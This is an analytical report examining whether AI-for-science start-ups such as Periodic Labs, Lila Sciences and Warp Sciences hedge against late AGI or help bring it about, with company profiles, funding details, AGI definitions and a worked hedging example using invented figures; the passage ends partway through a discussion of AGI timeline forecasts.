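# Whether AI-for-science companies are a hedge against late AGI or a contribution to reaching it

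## The argument and the terms it needs

AI-for-science companies build artificial intelligence for research, and several of them, including Periodic Labs, Lila Sciences and Medra, also build laboratories to test what the AI proposes. Their work is expensive and slow, because faster software does not speed up a furnace or a cell culture. That slowness has drawn the companies into a dispute about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which for most purposes means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Some observers see the companies as a sign that their founders do not expect AGI soon. Others think the companies are helping to bring AGI about, or are building what people will need once it exists.

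"AI for science" is a loose label for several things, and the dispute is hard to follow unless they are separated. A specialised predictor is a model for one scientific task, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. An AI scientist is an agent, usually built around a language model, that proposes hypotheses, plans tests and interprets results. The British research agency ARIA describes one it built in *Can an AI scientist really discover knowledge*. A Theorist, a Director and a Technician take turns, using three to six instruments, until the Director decides to submit a theory. Because the roles are separate, researchers can often tell whether a failure came from the hypothesis, the choice of experiment or the execution. An autonomous laboratory is a facility where software chooses the experiments and machines carry out most of them. Periodic's launch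 statement, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), distinguishes the agent from the laboratory, promising "AI scientists and the autonomous laboratories for them to operate". Together they form a closed loop, in which the result of each experiment helps to choose the next. *Who's working on it*, a post about AI-controlled experiments, reserves the term "AI scientist" for models inside such a loop, because a model outside one can only rework data that human scientists collected. Ordinary usage is broader and includes agents that work only on a computer.

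### The sceptic's question

The argument is that a founder who starts a laboratory that takes years to pay off presumably does not expect AGI soon. Suppose, for illustration, that a founder expects AGI in three years and the laboratory needs eight years to deliver a material worth selling. For the last five of those years, every competitor could use AGI to do the thinking, and a rival that started late might catch up quickly. A founder with that forecast would do better to wait or to work on AGI directly.

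A reader's comment at Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, applies the same thought to the large AI developers. The reader wondered why they give so little attention to models and tools for particular sciences, and guessed that they expect these to be trivial to build once language models rival the best researchers. If that guess is right, it is rational for a would-be science company to wait.

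The question is more urgent if AGI is expected soon. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said Anthropic was the only AI company it knew of with an official AGI timeline. Periodic introduced itself in the autumn of 2025, perhaps a year and a half before powerful AI would arrive on Anthropic's forecast. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), Google's leaders were also signalling by August 2026 that AGI was within reach.

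The same question has come up about other ventures. When OpenAI released Sora, its video generator, and Atlas, its web browser, the discussion under *Why is OpenAI releasing products like Sora and Atlas* produced two explanations. One was that a browser yields training data on AI acting as an agent, which would help in building a superintelligence. The other was that ordinary products let OpenAI survive as an ordinary technology company if AGI doesn't arrive for a few decades. The same product fits both a company racing towards AGI and one hedging against its late arrival, which suggests that a product line alone is weak evidence of when a company expects AGI.

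*The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, draws the inference more confidently. It covers six well-funded start-ups, including Discovery Loop, which the former Google AI chief Jeff Dean founded in August 2026 to automate research. FutureSearch's median date for Discovery Loop's first frontier model is January 2038, with a range from June 2029 to never. It concludes that investors in these start-ups do not believe in recursive self-improvement (AI that speeds up the making of better AI) and expect language models to plateau. In its view, they are betting on a narrow set of futures in which AI becomes hugely disruptive, but not for at least ten years.

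This is an inference about investors, who may not share the founders' views and can profit by selling a stake long before the product matures. It also depends on the premise that the start-ups must catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. That premise is reasonable for a company that aims to build a frontier model, since the largest computing capacity FutureSearch forecasts for any of the six at the end of 2028 is about a gigawatt, while OpenAI's Stargate programme is heading towards ten. But a company that rents its models and owns its instruments does not have to catch up. FutureSearch partly concedes this, because it treats Discovery Loop as a consumer of frontier models in its forecasts and asks whether it is an AGI company at all. The argument is therefore much weaker against a company with a materials laboratory than against a would-be rival to OpenAI.

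It is also hard to infer founders' beliefs from a company's existence, because forecasts change faster than companies do. The founding of a company shows, at best, what its founders believed at the time. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* describes how many experts came to expect AGI later than they had a year before, only for the mood to change again within months. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. A founder who leased laboratory space that autumn may now be running the company with different expectations.

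### The reply and its three premises

The reply at the centre of this dispute comes from a post on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss AI and its risks. Its author grants that the sceptic's question is sometimes a fair one, then turns to Sora 2, which OpenAI launched as a feed of AI-generated videos. A feed of videos looks like a waste of developers' time. Yet generating video, the author claims, requires a model of physics, space and causality, and AGI will need the same. The author finds the pattern clearer still in AI for science, names Periodic, Lila and Medra, and rests the case on three premises:

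1. Science is so broad that any AI able to do it would in effect be AGI.
2. Mastery of real-world science is one of the last abilities that AI needs in order to become AGI.
3. Once AGI exists, physical laboratories set up for its use will become immensely valuable.

From these the author concludes that the companies are no hedge, and that they are the most direct way to prepare for AGI's arrival.

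The first two premises are easy to confuse, but either could be true without the other. According to the first, ability in science is *sufficient* for AGI, because a system that has it also has everything else that matters. According to the second, that ability is *necessary* for AGI and comes late. In *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host, who is plainly sympathetic to Periodic, hopes for superintelligences confined to one domain, which could advance basic science without advanced skill in persuasion or in reading other minds. If such systems are possible, the first premise is false as it stands. The second could still be true, since AGI might need to master experiments even if a system can master them without being AGI.

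The third premise differs from the other two because it concerns the price of laboratories after AGI, and whether it holds doesn't depend on AI-for-science companies ever having trained a model. It is also the only one that directly addresses the sceptic's assumption that AGI will make an early laboratory obsolete. If AGI instead makes laboratories more useful, a founder who expects it soon has a reason to build one now.

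### Three conclusions that need separate arguments

The post makes three different claims within a few lines. The first is about what companies *believe*, since the sceptic asks why people who thought AGI was imminent would act as they do. The remark about Sora suggests the second, *acceleration*, which means that the work produces something AGI needs and so might make AGI arrive earlier. The stated conclusion is the third, *preparation*, which means building what will be useful once AGI exists, whether or not this changes when it arrives.

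A founder's forecast for AGI doesn't determine their motive for starting a company or the company's effect on when AGI arrives. A founder who thinks AGI is thirty years off may sell experimental data to a large AI developer and so bring AGI closer without expecting to. Another may be sure that AGI will arrive in 2028 and prepare by filling a warehouse with robots and spectrometers for it to use, which might not change when it arrives. A third may just want to find a better superconductor.

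The table below shows how far each premise, if true, would support each conclusion.

| Premise | The founders expect AGI soon | Acceleration | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science is so broad that an AI able to do it would be AGI | Weak: it could explain why people who want AGI choose science, but gives no date | Possible, if a company aims at science as a whole and not at one niche | None |
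| Real-world science is one of the last missing abilities | Some, if the founders think the other abilities are nearly in place | The most direct support, if the companies supply the ability sooner than others would | None |
| Laboratories configured for AGI will be immensely valuable | Some, if the founders are building for AGI and expect it within the laboratory's working life | None | Direct |

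None of the three premises directly supports the claim that the founders expect AGI soon, because the premises describe the world and become evidence about the founders only if the founders accept them and act on them. Some testimony comes from Rohan Pandey, a researcher at Periodic. In *Taking the Bitter Lesson Seriously*, he calls autonomous science the "most worthy problem" for an AI researcher who accepts the bitter lesson, the view that general methods which exploit more computation eventually beat hand-built expertise. His reason is that answers in physics, like those in mathematics and coding, can be checked, so a model can use the results to improve. This suggests that he isn't just waiting for AGI to arrive. But it is one employee's view, in an essay that also advertises jobs at Periodic, and someone could think science is the best problem for AI research while holding almost any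 forecast of when AGI will arrive.

The middle column includes a condition that the first two premises don't establish. If both premises are true, somebody has to build an AI that can do science before there can be AGI. But it doesn't follow that Periodic or Lila will be the one to build it, or that the large developers would have taken longer without them. Showing acceleration requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

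Not every kind of AI for science counts equally. *Scientific discovery as a training environment for Superintelligence*, by the blogger shash42, proposes discovery as the successor to training on internet text, which is clearly an acceleration claim. It also warns that narrow successes like AlphaFold are not enough, because the training has to produce general scientific reasoning, and that most science needs human studies or wet laboratories and cannot run in a digital simulation. So a company that makes only specialised predictors gets little support from the first premise, while one that owns an autonomous laboratory but trains no models gets its support mainly from the third.

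Preparation and acceleration are the hardest pair to tell apart. The Latent Space article, replying to a reader who thought science models might soon be trivial, grants that a future "GPT-7" may be clever enough to design simulations of human biology, but insists that many other players would have enabled it by improving simulators and building automated data infrastructure. That work is preparation if GPT-7 needs the infrastructure to *use* its abilities, and acceleration if it needs the infrastructure to *acquire* them. The reply can be read either way, and the two readings call for different evidence.

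### Which risk a hedge is against

A hedge is an investment that pays more in the outcomes where one's main bet pays less. The phrase "hedge against AGI timelines" doesn't specify which outcome is the bad one. An investor whose fortune depends on AGI arriving soon might hedge against late AGI by buying into a science company, because useful materials and drugs will sell even if AGI is late. A pharmaceutical firm whose business assumes that human experts stay scarce might hedge against early AGI by buying a robotic laboratory that would become far more valuable if AGI arrived early.

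The ambiguity of "hedge" causes confusion in the LessWrong post, which denies that the companies are a hedge against *imminent* AGI. Literally, this means that they don't protect anyone if AGI comes early. Yet the third premise, that laboratories will soar in value once AGI exists, implies nearly the opposite. The intended denial is evidently that the companies are a bet on AGI being far away, which is what the sceptics allege. Without a qualifier, then, "hedge" is best taken to mean protection against AGI coming late.

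Even if an AI-for-science company is a hedge against late AGI in this sense, that does not show that its backers expect AGI to be late. People hedge against outcomes they think unlikely. Somebody who gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2030 may sensibly invest some money in case it doesn't.

### What counts as AGI

Whether experimental science is among the last missing abilities depends on what AGI has to be able to do, and the definitions in circulation differ on exactly this point. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sets several side by side. Google DeepMind's scheme of 2023 grades AI by its performance on *non-physical* tasks, from "Emerging", on a par with unskilled people, to "Superhuman", better than every skilled person. OpenAI's charter of 2018 asks for autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", and makes no exception for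 work with the hands. (Since it says "most", a system that never touched a test tube might still qualify, depending on how much of the economy's value comes from physical labour.)

Anthropic's "powerful AI", as Redwood quotes it, belongs with the first group. It requires intellectual ability at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology and engineering. A definition based on jobs is not much easier to apply. When someone at the blog Astral Codex Ten gave a 25% chance that an AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a reader asked whether plumbing is knowledge work, given how much a plumber has to know. One could ask the same about a laboratory technician's work.

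Under the narrow definition, AGI can do nearly all *intellectual* work at least as well as skilled people. This is the usual meaning, and the one intended by "AGI" unless otherwise specified. Under the wide definition, AGI must also do most *physical* work that people do. Experimental science involves both kinds of work. Choosing an experiment and working out why it failed is intellectual, while loading a furnace or noticing by feel that a valve is sticking is at least partly physical.

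Each definition strengthens one premise and weakens another. The wide definition makes the second premise much easier to believe, because an AI that cannot run an experiment is not yet AGI, however well it reasons. But AGI would then arrive already able to do bench work, so a laboratory built early around special-purpose robots would have less of a head start, though AGI would still need the instruments. On the narrow definition, AGI could arrive with no ability to do physical work. The third premise is then most plausible, because many capable AI systems would need laboratories to work in, but the second premise is reduced to the claim that planning and interpreting experiments will be among the last intellectual skills AI acquires. Anyone who wants to use both premises at full strength has to avoid switching definitions between them.

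## What the companies are building and what they say it is for

At least some of the companies sell AI tools or laboratory services long before they discover anything of their own, unlike the laboratory in the sceptic's example, which earns nothing for eight years. Some of them hardly need to train a general model. How much a company's existence reveals about its founders' forecasts therefore depends partly on what it owns and who pays it. Most of the evidence about the companies' aims comes from founders and their investors, who benefit if the work sounds important and the market sounds large.

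### Periodic Labs

Liam Fedus and Ekin Dogus Cubuk founded Periodic in San Francisco in May 2025. Fedus studied physics before moving into machine learning. At OpenAI, he helped create ChatGPT and led post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. Cubuk led the work at Google DeepMind on GNoME, a system that in 2023 predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and marked about 380,000 of them as stable candidates. Contrary Research, an investor-run site that profiles private companies, traces Periodic's founding idea to what GNoME left undone. A predicted crystal still has to be made, and most predictions fail at that step.

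机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), a Chinese-language account of a podcast interview with Fedus, describes how the founders went from there to starting a company. They noticed that GNoME used active learning, in which a model helps pick the data it will learn from next, but not language models. They decided that language models, physics simulation and a high-throughput laboratory should be combined.

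The laboratory does powder synthesis, a cheap and general way to make solid materials. A robot mixes powders of existing materials in chosen proportions and heats them until they react. Many superconductors and magnets are made this way. The robot doesn't need much dexterity, and Cubuk has compared what it needs to that of the coffee-making robots in airports. This matters for the sceptic's calculation because Periodic doesn't have to wait a decade for better robotics before it can run experiments in quantity. Fedus also favours starting with materials because the experiments produce results fairly quickly and good simulators already exist for many substances.

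It is harder to judge how autonomous the laboratory is. In 2025, the "autonomous laboratories" of Periodic's launch statement were still a goal. ETCentric's *AI Startup Periodic Labs Raises $300M for Scientific Research*, which relays New York Times reporting, describes a makeshift site in San Francisco at the time of the launch and plans for a much larger one in Menlo Park. Periodic's researchers were to guide the experiments at first, while AI analysed them. The company hoped the models would learn to run similar experiments on their own. By October 2026, Fedus was describing Menlo Park as the place where the company checks its models' ideas.

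Periodic is automating a loop in which a model reads the literature and runs quantum-mechanical calculations to narrow down the candidates. The laboratory makes and measures the most promising ones, and the measurements go back into the model's training. When a measurement contradicts a calculation, the measurement takes precedence.

Published results are a poor substitute for this, Fedus argues. Two groups that run the same experiment may reach different conclusions, and papers leave out details that decide whether a synthesis works. Failures hardly ever appear in print. Contrary Research gives the example of formation enthalpy, the energy needed to assemble atoms into a given structure. The published values are so noisy that a model trained on them can't predict the next compound well enough to be useful. Periodic therefore tries to record the hypothesis behind each experiment and how it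 was carried out, as well as the result. (Its scientists tried wearing GoPro cameras around the laboratory and didn't much like it, so they now record voice notes and upload their notebooks.)

Periodic starts with an existing model, continues its pre-training on simulation and experimental data (mid-training), and then post-trains it with experimental results as the reward. This approach means Periodic doesn't have to catch up with OpenAI and can build on better general models as they appear, provided it can get access to them. Its first release, in September 2026, was Periodic Neon, a model for interpreting X-ray diffraction patterns.

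The declared goal is a high-temperature superconductor, a material that carries current without resistance and does not need extreme cooling. The best result at ordinary pressure that the founders cite is about 135 kelvin, or roughly −138 °C. Researchers have tried for decades to improve on such figures, and some claims have been retracted. Taken alone, this goal fits the sceptic's picture of a project that might take longer than AGI. The founders describe it as a tree of smaller goals, such as automated synthesis and automated measurement, each worth achieving even if the superconductor is never found.

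In the meantime, they sell to industry. Anjney Midha, who led the first investment in Periodic for the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, writes in *Investing in Periodic Labs* (2025) that the company was already working with customers in space, defence and semiconductors at its launch. It was helping chip makers with heat dissipation and training agents to automate simulations. Contrary Research reports that Periodic had revenue by March 2026, but the amount and the pricing are not public. The founders say they want a commercial company because commercial success will pay for more science.

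This revenue makes a slow laboratory weaker evidence that its founders expect AGI late, because even a founder who expects it soon may well start a company that has customers in its first year. But the customers would have to keep paying, and that depends on whether experience with superconductors helps a model with magnetism, let alone with fluid mechanics. The founders admit they don't know whether it will. If it doesn't, Periodic would have to build a separate system for each kind of customer, at much greater expense.

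Periodic Labs raised a $300 million seed round in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $1.3 billion. The investors included Nvidia, Jeff Bezos, Eric Schmidt and Jeff Dean, who has since founded Discovery Loop. Three sources roughly agree on the valuation in a later round, but not on its size or whether it closed. Contrary Research describes talks in March 2026 about raising $500 million at a valuation of $7 billion, and could not confirm in June that the round had closed. gentic.news' *Periodic Labs Hits $7.5B Valuation, Raises $500M for AI Science*, a machine-written summary of a Forbes article, reports at least $500 million at $7.5 billion. Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists a completed round of $750 million at $7.5 billion, dated June 2026.

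The last two also name the investor AMP, which gentic.news identifies as Midha's new firm. If that is right, the same person led both the first round and the one that multiplied the valuation nearly sixfold, so the new price reflects fewer independent opinions than it seems to. Contrary Research attributes the increase to early sales, since Periodic had no scientific breakthrough to show. It also compares the price with those of listed companies in related fields. Schrödinger, which sells physics-based simulation software, had revenue of $256 million in 2025 and a market value of $1.1 billion in June 2026. Investors in Periodic evidently expect something that Schrödinger's shareholders don't. That could be AGI, a superconductor or faster growth, and it is impossible to tell which from the price alone.

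### Lila Sciences and Radical AI

Lila has a broader scope than Periodic. Flagship Pioneering, a venture firm that creates biotechnology companies in-house, started it in 2023 to work across the life sciences, chemistry and materials. Geoffrey von Maltzahn, a Flagship partner, leads the company, and the geneticist George Church is its chief scientist. Lila calls its closed-loop laboratories AI Science Factories, according to Fierce Biotech's *Flagship's Lila Sciences lands $235M to expand AI-powered autonomous research labs*. As of September 2025, Lila planned to open new sites in Boston, San Francisco and London.

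Von Maltzahn describes the factories as the body that a superintelligent mind for science needs. He calls that mind "scientific superintelligence", meaning an AI that can power a fully automated scientific method. An AI could do this without being able to negotiate a contract or manage a company. So Lila could reach its goal without reaching AGI on either the narrow or the wide definition, unless science requires every other ability as well.

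Lila says its technology has already led to thousands of discoveries. That number is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a discovery, since a routine measurement of a new compound might qualify. Lila made more specific claims in March 2025, when it launched and announced new funding. It said it had produced language models with state-of-the-art scientific reasoning, genetic medicines that outperformed commercial ones, and hundreds of new antibodies, peptides and other binding molecules. An outside laboratory could in principle check the claim about genetic medicines.

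Lila announced $200 million in funding in March 2025 and another $235 million in September. In October it extended the September round to $350 million at a valuation above $1.3 billion, with Nvidia's venture arm among the investors. Contrary Research, in its 2026 profile of Periodic, put Lila's total funding at $550.7 million. That was more than Periodic's disclosed total at the time, although Periodic would have overtaken Lila if Forge's entry is correct.

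Radical AI, founded in New York in 2024, has a much narrower aim. Its software screens billions of possible compositions and predicts their structures and properties, and its laboratory then makes and tests a small selection. The laboratory can create and characterise more than 25 alloys a day, according to *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026). Joseph Krause, the chief executive, says that the steps overlap, so the system may be reading papers and planning the next experiment while instruments are still measuring the last sample. The chief science officer, Gerbrand Ceder, was previously a principal investigator at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's autonomous laboratory, so the idea predates this group of start-ups.

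Rock-Torcivia also repeats a market-research firm's claim that researchers with AI assistance discover 44% more materials. The same figure appeared in a 2024 paper by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the university publicly disavowed the paper in May 2025. The output of the companies' own laboratories is a safer basis for judging them than this figure.

Radical AI raised $55 million in July 2025, in a round led by the venture arm of the aerospace and defence company RTX, and reportedly another $60 million later. In August 2025 it won a US Air Force contract to speed up the search for high-entropy alloys, which mix several metals in substantial proportions, for use in hypersonic flight. The Air Force has reason to pay for a search for heat-resistant alloys whether AGI is three years away or thirty, so the contract is almost no evidence about when Radical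 AI's founders expect AGI.

### Laboratories for hire

Warp Sciences sells laboratory work. Kevin Weil, who previously led science at OpenAI, announced the company on 22 October 2026. His co-founders include DJ Patil, a former US chief data scientist, and Manohar Paluri, who came from AI research at Meta. Inc. Russia reports that Warp raised $215 million in a round led by the venture firm Lightspeed, at a valuation of $865 million including the new money.

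Warp's business starts once somebody has found a promising molecule. Chemists then have to make many slightly different versions of it and test each one to see which works best as a drug. *AI創薬を支える「作って試す」仕事* (中村, 2026), an article on the bench work that AI drug discovery still requires, explains that Warp's pharmaceutical and biotechnology clients decide which molecules to pursue. Warp makes and tests them. Its AI does not have to choose a research question, so the company is building a contract laboratory that may gradually become autonomous, rather than an AI scientist in the usual sense.

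Experienced chemists will do the work at first, wearing cameras and gloves with sensors, and the recordings will help train robots to do the same tasks. Premji Invest, an investor in Warp, says the company also plans to record the conditions and outcome of each reaction in a standard form, including the reactions that fail. The AI could then learn which conditions produce the intended substance, though interpreting the records will still take a chemist's knowledge. Warp has only just announced itself and has published no data on how much time or money the automation saves, so its valuation is based on what it plans to do.

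Demand for Warp's services has a lot to do with China. American biotechnology companies have for years outsourced this kind of chemistry to Chinese contractors such as WuXi AppTec. In December 2025 the United States passed the BIOSECURE Act, which restricts federal purchases from biotechnology companies that the government considers a security risk. In June 2026 the US defence department put WuXi AppTec on a list of companies it regards as linked to the Chinese military, though in August a federal court temporarily blocked the resulting restrictions. A drug company that worries about losing its supplier may turn to Warp without having any opinion about AGI.

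Medra, a San Francisco company, also automates bench work for biology. Its robots operate standard laboratory instruments, so customers don't need a facility designed around custom machines. Medra is therefore closer to a supplier of laboratory automation than to a rival of OpenAI, and its business doesn't seem to imply a forecast of either early or late AGI.

### Science inside the general AI developers

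The large AI developers also do scientific work, and most of them start with a model. Google DeepMind has the longest record. Two of its researchers won a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024 for the protein model AlphaFold, and the company still works on materials, biology and weather. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company under Google's parent Alphabet, applies the protein work to drug design, and its partners include Eli Lilly and Novartis. Microsoft has MatterGen, a model that designs inorganic materials, and sells materials simulation through its cloud service.

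Contrary Research judges that DeepMind and Microsoft have computing power no start-up can match but have concentrated on prediction, leaving experiments to companies like Periodic. It adds that materials research has to compete for attention with DeepMind's many other projects. Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it would set up an automated materials laboratory in the United Kingdom, with superconductors among its subjects, which weakens the claim that it is leaving experiments to others. If an AGI developer builds much the same laboratory as Periodic, it is difficult to argue that building one shows a lack of faith in AGI.

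OpenAI has gone furthest in mathematics, which needs no laboratory. In October 2026 it released 722 manuscripts in 17 fields, all of which it says came from an unreleased general model. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking mode. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a proof related to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. About ten thousand agents had worked on the proof for about 88 hours. That announcement led to a dispute over credit and priority, and the manuscripts have also drawn doubts.

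The Chinese report of Fedus's interview uses this episode to make the case for Periodic. A computer can check a mathematical proof written in the formal language Lean, but no such program can establish whether an alloy will crack at high temperature. Only some of the 722 manuscripts came with formal proofs, so even the mathematics has not all been checked this way yet. Still, the contrast explains why a general developer can treat mathematics as one more application of its model, while for materials science it must build or rent a way to test results.

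Anthropic, like OpenAI, puts its general model first and treats science as one of its uses. Its Claude for Life Sciences, launched in October 2025, connects that model to research databases and laboratory software that scientists already use.

Staff have moved from these developers to the start-ups. Fedus and Weil came from OpenAI, Cubuk from Google DeepMind, and Rishabh Agarwal, a founding member of Periodic, from Meta's Superintelligence Labs, where he had stayed for five months. Financial Express' *IITian rejects Meta’s million-dollar job offer to launch an Nvidia-backed startup* reports that he gave up a package worth about $10 million. He said he wanted a different kind of risk and impact after years at the biggest laboratories. His departure does not establish that he thought superintelligence was far off. Few people would leave such a project just before it succeeded, but he could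 have wanted the change while expecting AGI within two years, or because he thought Meta in particular would not be the one to build it.

### What the founders say about AGI

Observer's *Jeff Bezos-Backed Startup Receives $300M Seed Round to Build an A.I. Scientist* (2025) makes the plainest statement about Periodic, that the company has no plans to build consumer products or pursue AGI. This is the reporter's wording, and the article quotes Fedus himself only as saying that the goal is to create an AI scientist. Whether that goal excludes AGI depends on whether an AI scientist has to be general, which is the first premise of the argument this report examines. So even if the reporter is right about the company's plans, Periodic might work toward AGI without intending to.

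Fedus has been more direct about what AI is for. The American Bazaar (2025) quotes him as saying that AI's main objective "is not to automate white-collar work" and that it should accelerate science. This disagrees with the emphasis on economically valuable work in OpenAI's charter, but the disagreement is about priorities and doesn't imply when AGI will arrive. Fedus could think that AI will automate office work next year and still find that less interesting than accelerating science.

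In an October 2026 interview, Fedus asks the listener to imagine a superintelligent system that has surveyed everything people know. It discards claims that are inconsistent with the rest, runs some simulations and arrives at several hypotheses about the world. Fedus argues that the system can only keep thinking unless it has a way to act on them, and that somebody has to do the experiment to find out which is true. The launch statement that Marginal Revolution reproduced made the same point a year earlier, describing intelligence as "necessary, but not sufficient" for new knowledge.

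If Fedus believes this, he has a reason to build a laboratory whether superintelligence is near or far. That contradicts the sceptic's assumption that a founder with short timelines would wait. It does not show that Fedus has short timelines, because the thought experiment applies equally to someone who expects superintelligence in 2060. The belief is also convenient for someone who owns a laboratory, but readers can assess his reasoning without relying on his sincerity.

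People involved with Periodic describe its work in different ways. Pandey's essay on the bitter lesson presents autonomous science as a good direction for AI research in general, which comes closer to calling it a route to AGI. Cubuk emphasises science. He says that even the cleverest people go through many rounds of trial and error before they discover anything, and that a language model unable to do the same "won't discover science". Midha, the investor, wrote in 2025 that work in condensed-matter physics at Stanford had shown the leading models to be worse than human researchers at analysing experimental data. He offered this as a reason to fund Periodic, but such a weakness in 2025 is compatible with almost any forecast for AGI.

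Lila states the larger ambition and is the only one of these start-ups whose product description mentions superintelligence. Von Maltzahn presents the results so far as early glimpses of an era of scientific superintelligence. He clearly doesn't think powerful AI is so distant that Lila can ignore it, at least within science. It would be odd to call Lila a bet against superintelligence when the company promises it, though the promise might be marketing.

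Weil presents Warp as an application of AI. When he announced the company, he said he wanted to take AI out of the browser and into real laboratories, and to increase US research capacity. His move from OpenAI to Warp is consistent with two explanations. He may have expected OpenAI's models to become so capable that laboratories would become the bottleneck, or he may have concluded that better models alone would not do much for drug research.

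The table leaves out Medra and Isomorphic Labs, whose positions are clear enough from what they sell.

| Company | Physical laboratory | AI it trains or adapts | Who pays for the work | Stated aim regarding AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic Labs | Yes, in Menlo Park | Adapts large models with its own experimental data | Investors; customers in semiconductors, space and defence | An AI scientist; no plans to pursue AGI, according to Observer |
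| Lila Sciences | Yes, its AI Science Factories | Says it has produced its own language models | Investors; other revenue unclear | Superintelligence within science |
| Radical AI | Yes, in New York | Predictive models for materials, with software that reads papers and plans experiments | Investors; the US Air Force | Faster discovery of materials, independent of AGI |
| Warp Sciences | Under development in the United States | Plans to train robots on recordings of chemists at work | Investors; drug and biotechnology companies | An application of AI to laboratory work |
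| Google DeepMind | Announced for the United Kingdom | Trains general models and specialised predictors | Alphabet | AGI is the company's mission, and science a main use of it |
| OpenAI | None needed for its mathematics | Trains general models | Investors; users of its general products | AGI is the company's mission, and science an application |

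## When an investment is a hedge against late AGI

A robotic laboratory and a simulation software company both count as AI for science, but they would probably not prosper in the same future. Whether a stake in either one hedges a bet on early AGI depends on how its value moves with that bet, whatever its founders believe. The usual measure in finance is covariance. The stake is a hedge if its payoff has negative covariance with the bet's payoff, which means it tends to be worth more than its average when the bet is worth less than its average.

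### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose AGI arrives early (before 2030) with probability 0.3, in the middle (during the 2030s) with probability 0.4, and late (in 2040 or after, or never) with probability 0.3. An investor owns a general AI portfolio of shares in the large developers and their suppliers, and is thinking of adding either a laboratory company or a specialised science software firm. The values are in billions of dollars and ignore interest.

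| Asset | Early AGI (0.3) | Middle (0.4) | Late AGI (0.3) | Average | Covariance with the portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI portfolio | 10 | 4 | 1 | 4.9 | |
| Laboratory company | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3.6 | +5.8 |
| Specialised science software firm | 0.2 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.56 | −3.7 |

The covariance comes from multiplying the portfolio's distance from its average by the other asset's distance from its own in each outcome, weighting each product by the outcome's probability, and adding the results. If AGI is early, the portfolio is 5.1 above its average and the laboratory 2.4 above, which contributes 0.3 × 5.1 × 2.4, or about 3.7. The middle outcome adds 0.2. If AGI is late, both are below average, so their product is positive and adds another 1.9. The total is +5.8, so the laboratory increases the investor's bet on early AGI. The software firm's total is −3.7, so only it is a hedge.

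The software firm does badly if AGI is early because a general system could write rival software or make the predictions itself, much as the reader at Latent Space guessed. The laboratory does well because the example assumes that capable AI would need somewhere to run experiments. That assumption accounts for nearly all of the result. If x is the laboratory's value when AGI is early, and nothing else changes, the covariance is 1.53x − 3.42. The covariance turns negative, and the laboratory counts as a hedge, once x falls below about $2.2 billion. That threshold is slightly above the $2 billion the laboratory is worth if AGI is late.

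Other changes could also reverse the sign, but they would have to be larger. The laboratory's value if AGI is late would have to rise from $2 billion to more than $6.9 billion, perhaps because it had found an excellent superconductor. Its value in the middle outcome would have to exceed $19 billion. So people who disagree about whether a laboratory is a hedge disagree mostly about its price soon after AGI arrives, which is the subject of the LessWrong post's third premise. Someone who accepts that premise has to deny that the laboratory is a hedge. The sceptic expects a late starter with AGI to catch up quickly, which implies a low x and makes the laboratory a hedge.

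People also use "hedge" more loosely, for anything that loses less than their main bet when that bet goes wrong. Suppose the investor can buy each asset at its average value. If AGI is late, a dollar in the portfolio shrinks to 20 cents and a dollar in the laboratory to 56 cents, while a dollar in the software firm grows to $1.92. Moving money from the portfolio to the laboratory therefore reduces the loss from late AGI, even though the covariance is positive. A sceptic who means only this may well be right about the laboratories, but the criticism is weak because shares in a supermarket chain would also reduce the loss.

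Whether an investment is a hedge also depends on what the investor already owns. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a household that lives largely on its wages and would lose from a sudden jump in AI's productivity. In the main numerical case, the jump raises the economy's total consumption by half but cuts the household's by a quarter. Shares in AI companies pay off if the jump happens, so the household buys them as partial insurance. With a 1% chance of the jump in each period, their price relative to dividends is roughly double that of other shares. For this household, the laboratory company in the table would be a hedge against *early* AGI. Chen explains in the preface that AI agents wrote the rest of the paper and describes some of their mistakes, so the estimates are less reliable than the mechanism, which comes from earlier work by Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas.

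### Where the probabilities might come from

No forecaster has published the probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and current forecasts differ a great deal, partly because they concern different things.

AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts several milestones, including the Automated Coder. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later update, from August, includes a simple calculation that gives a similar date. Kokotajlo estimates that AI already makes engineers twice as fast, that the gain over unaided work doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain must then grow from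 1 (twice as fast) to 19 (twenty times as fast), which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date in the spring of 2028.

His colleague Brendan Halstead is more cautious. He gives the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, after lowering the model's figures because they seemed too confident. An Automated Coder is not yet AGI, which AI Futures Project defines as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its members' probabilities for AGI before 2030 should therefore be lower than their probabilities for the coder.

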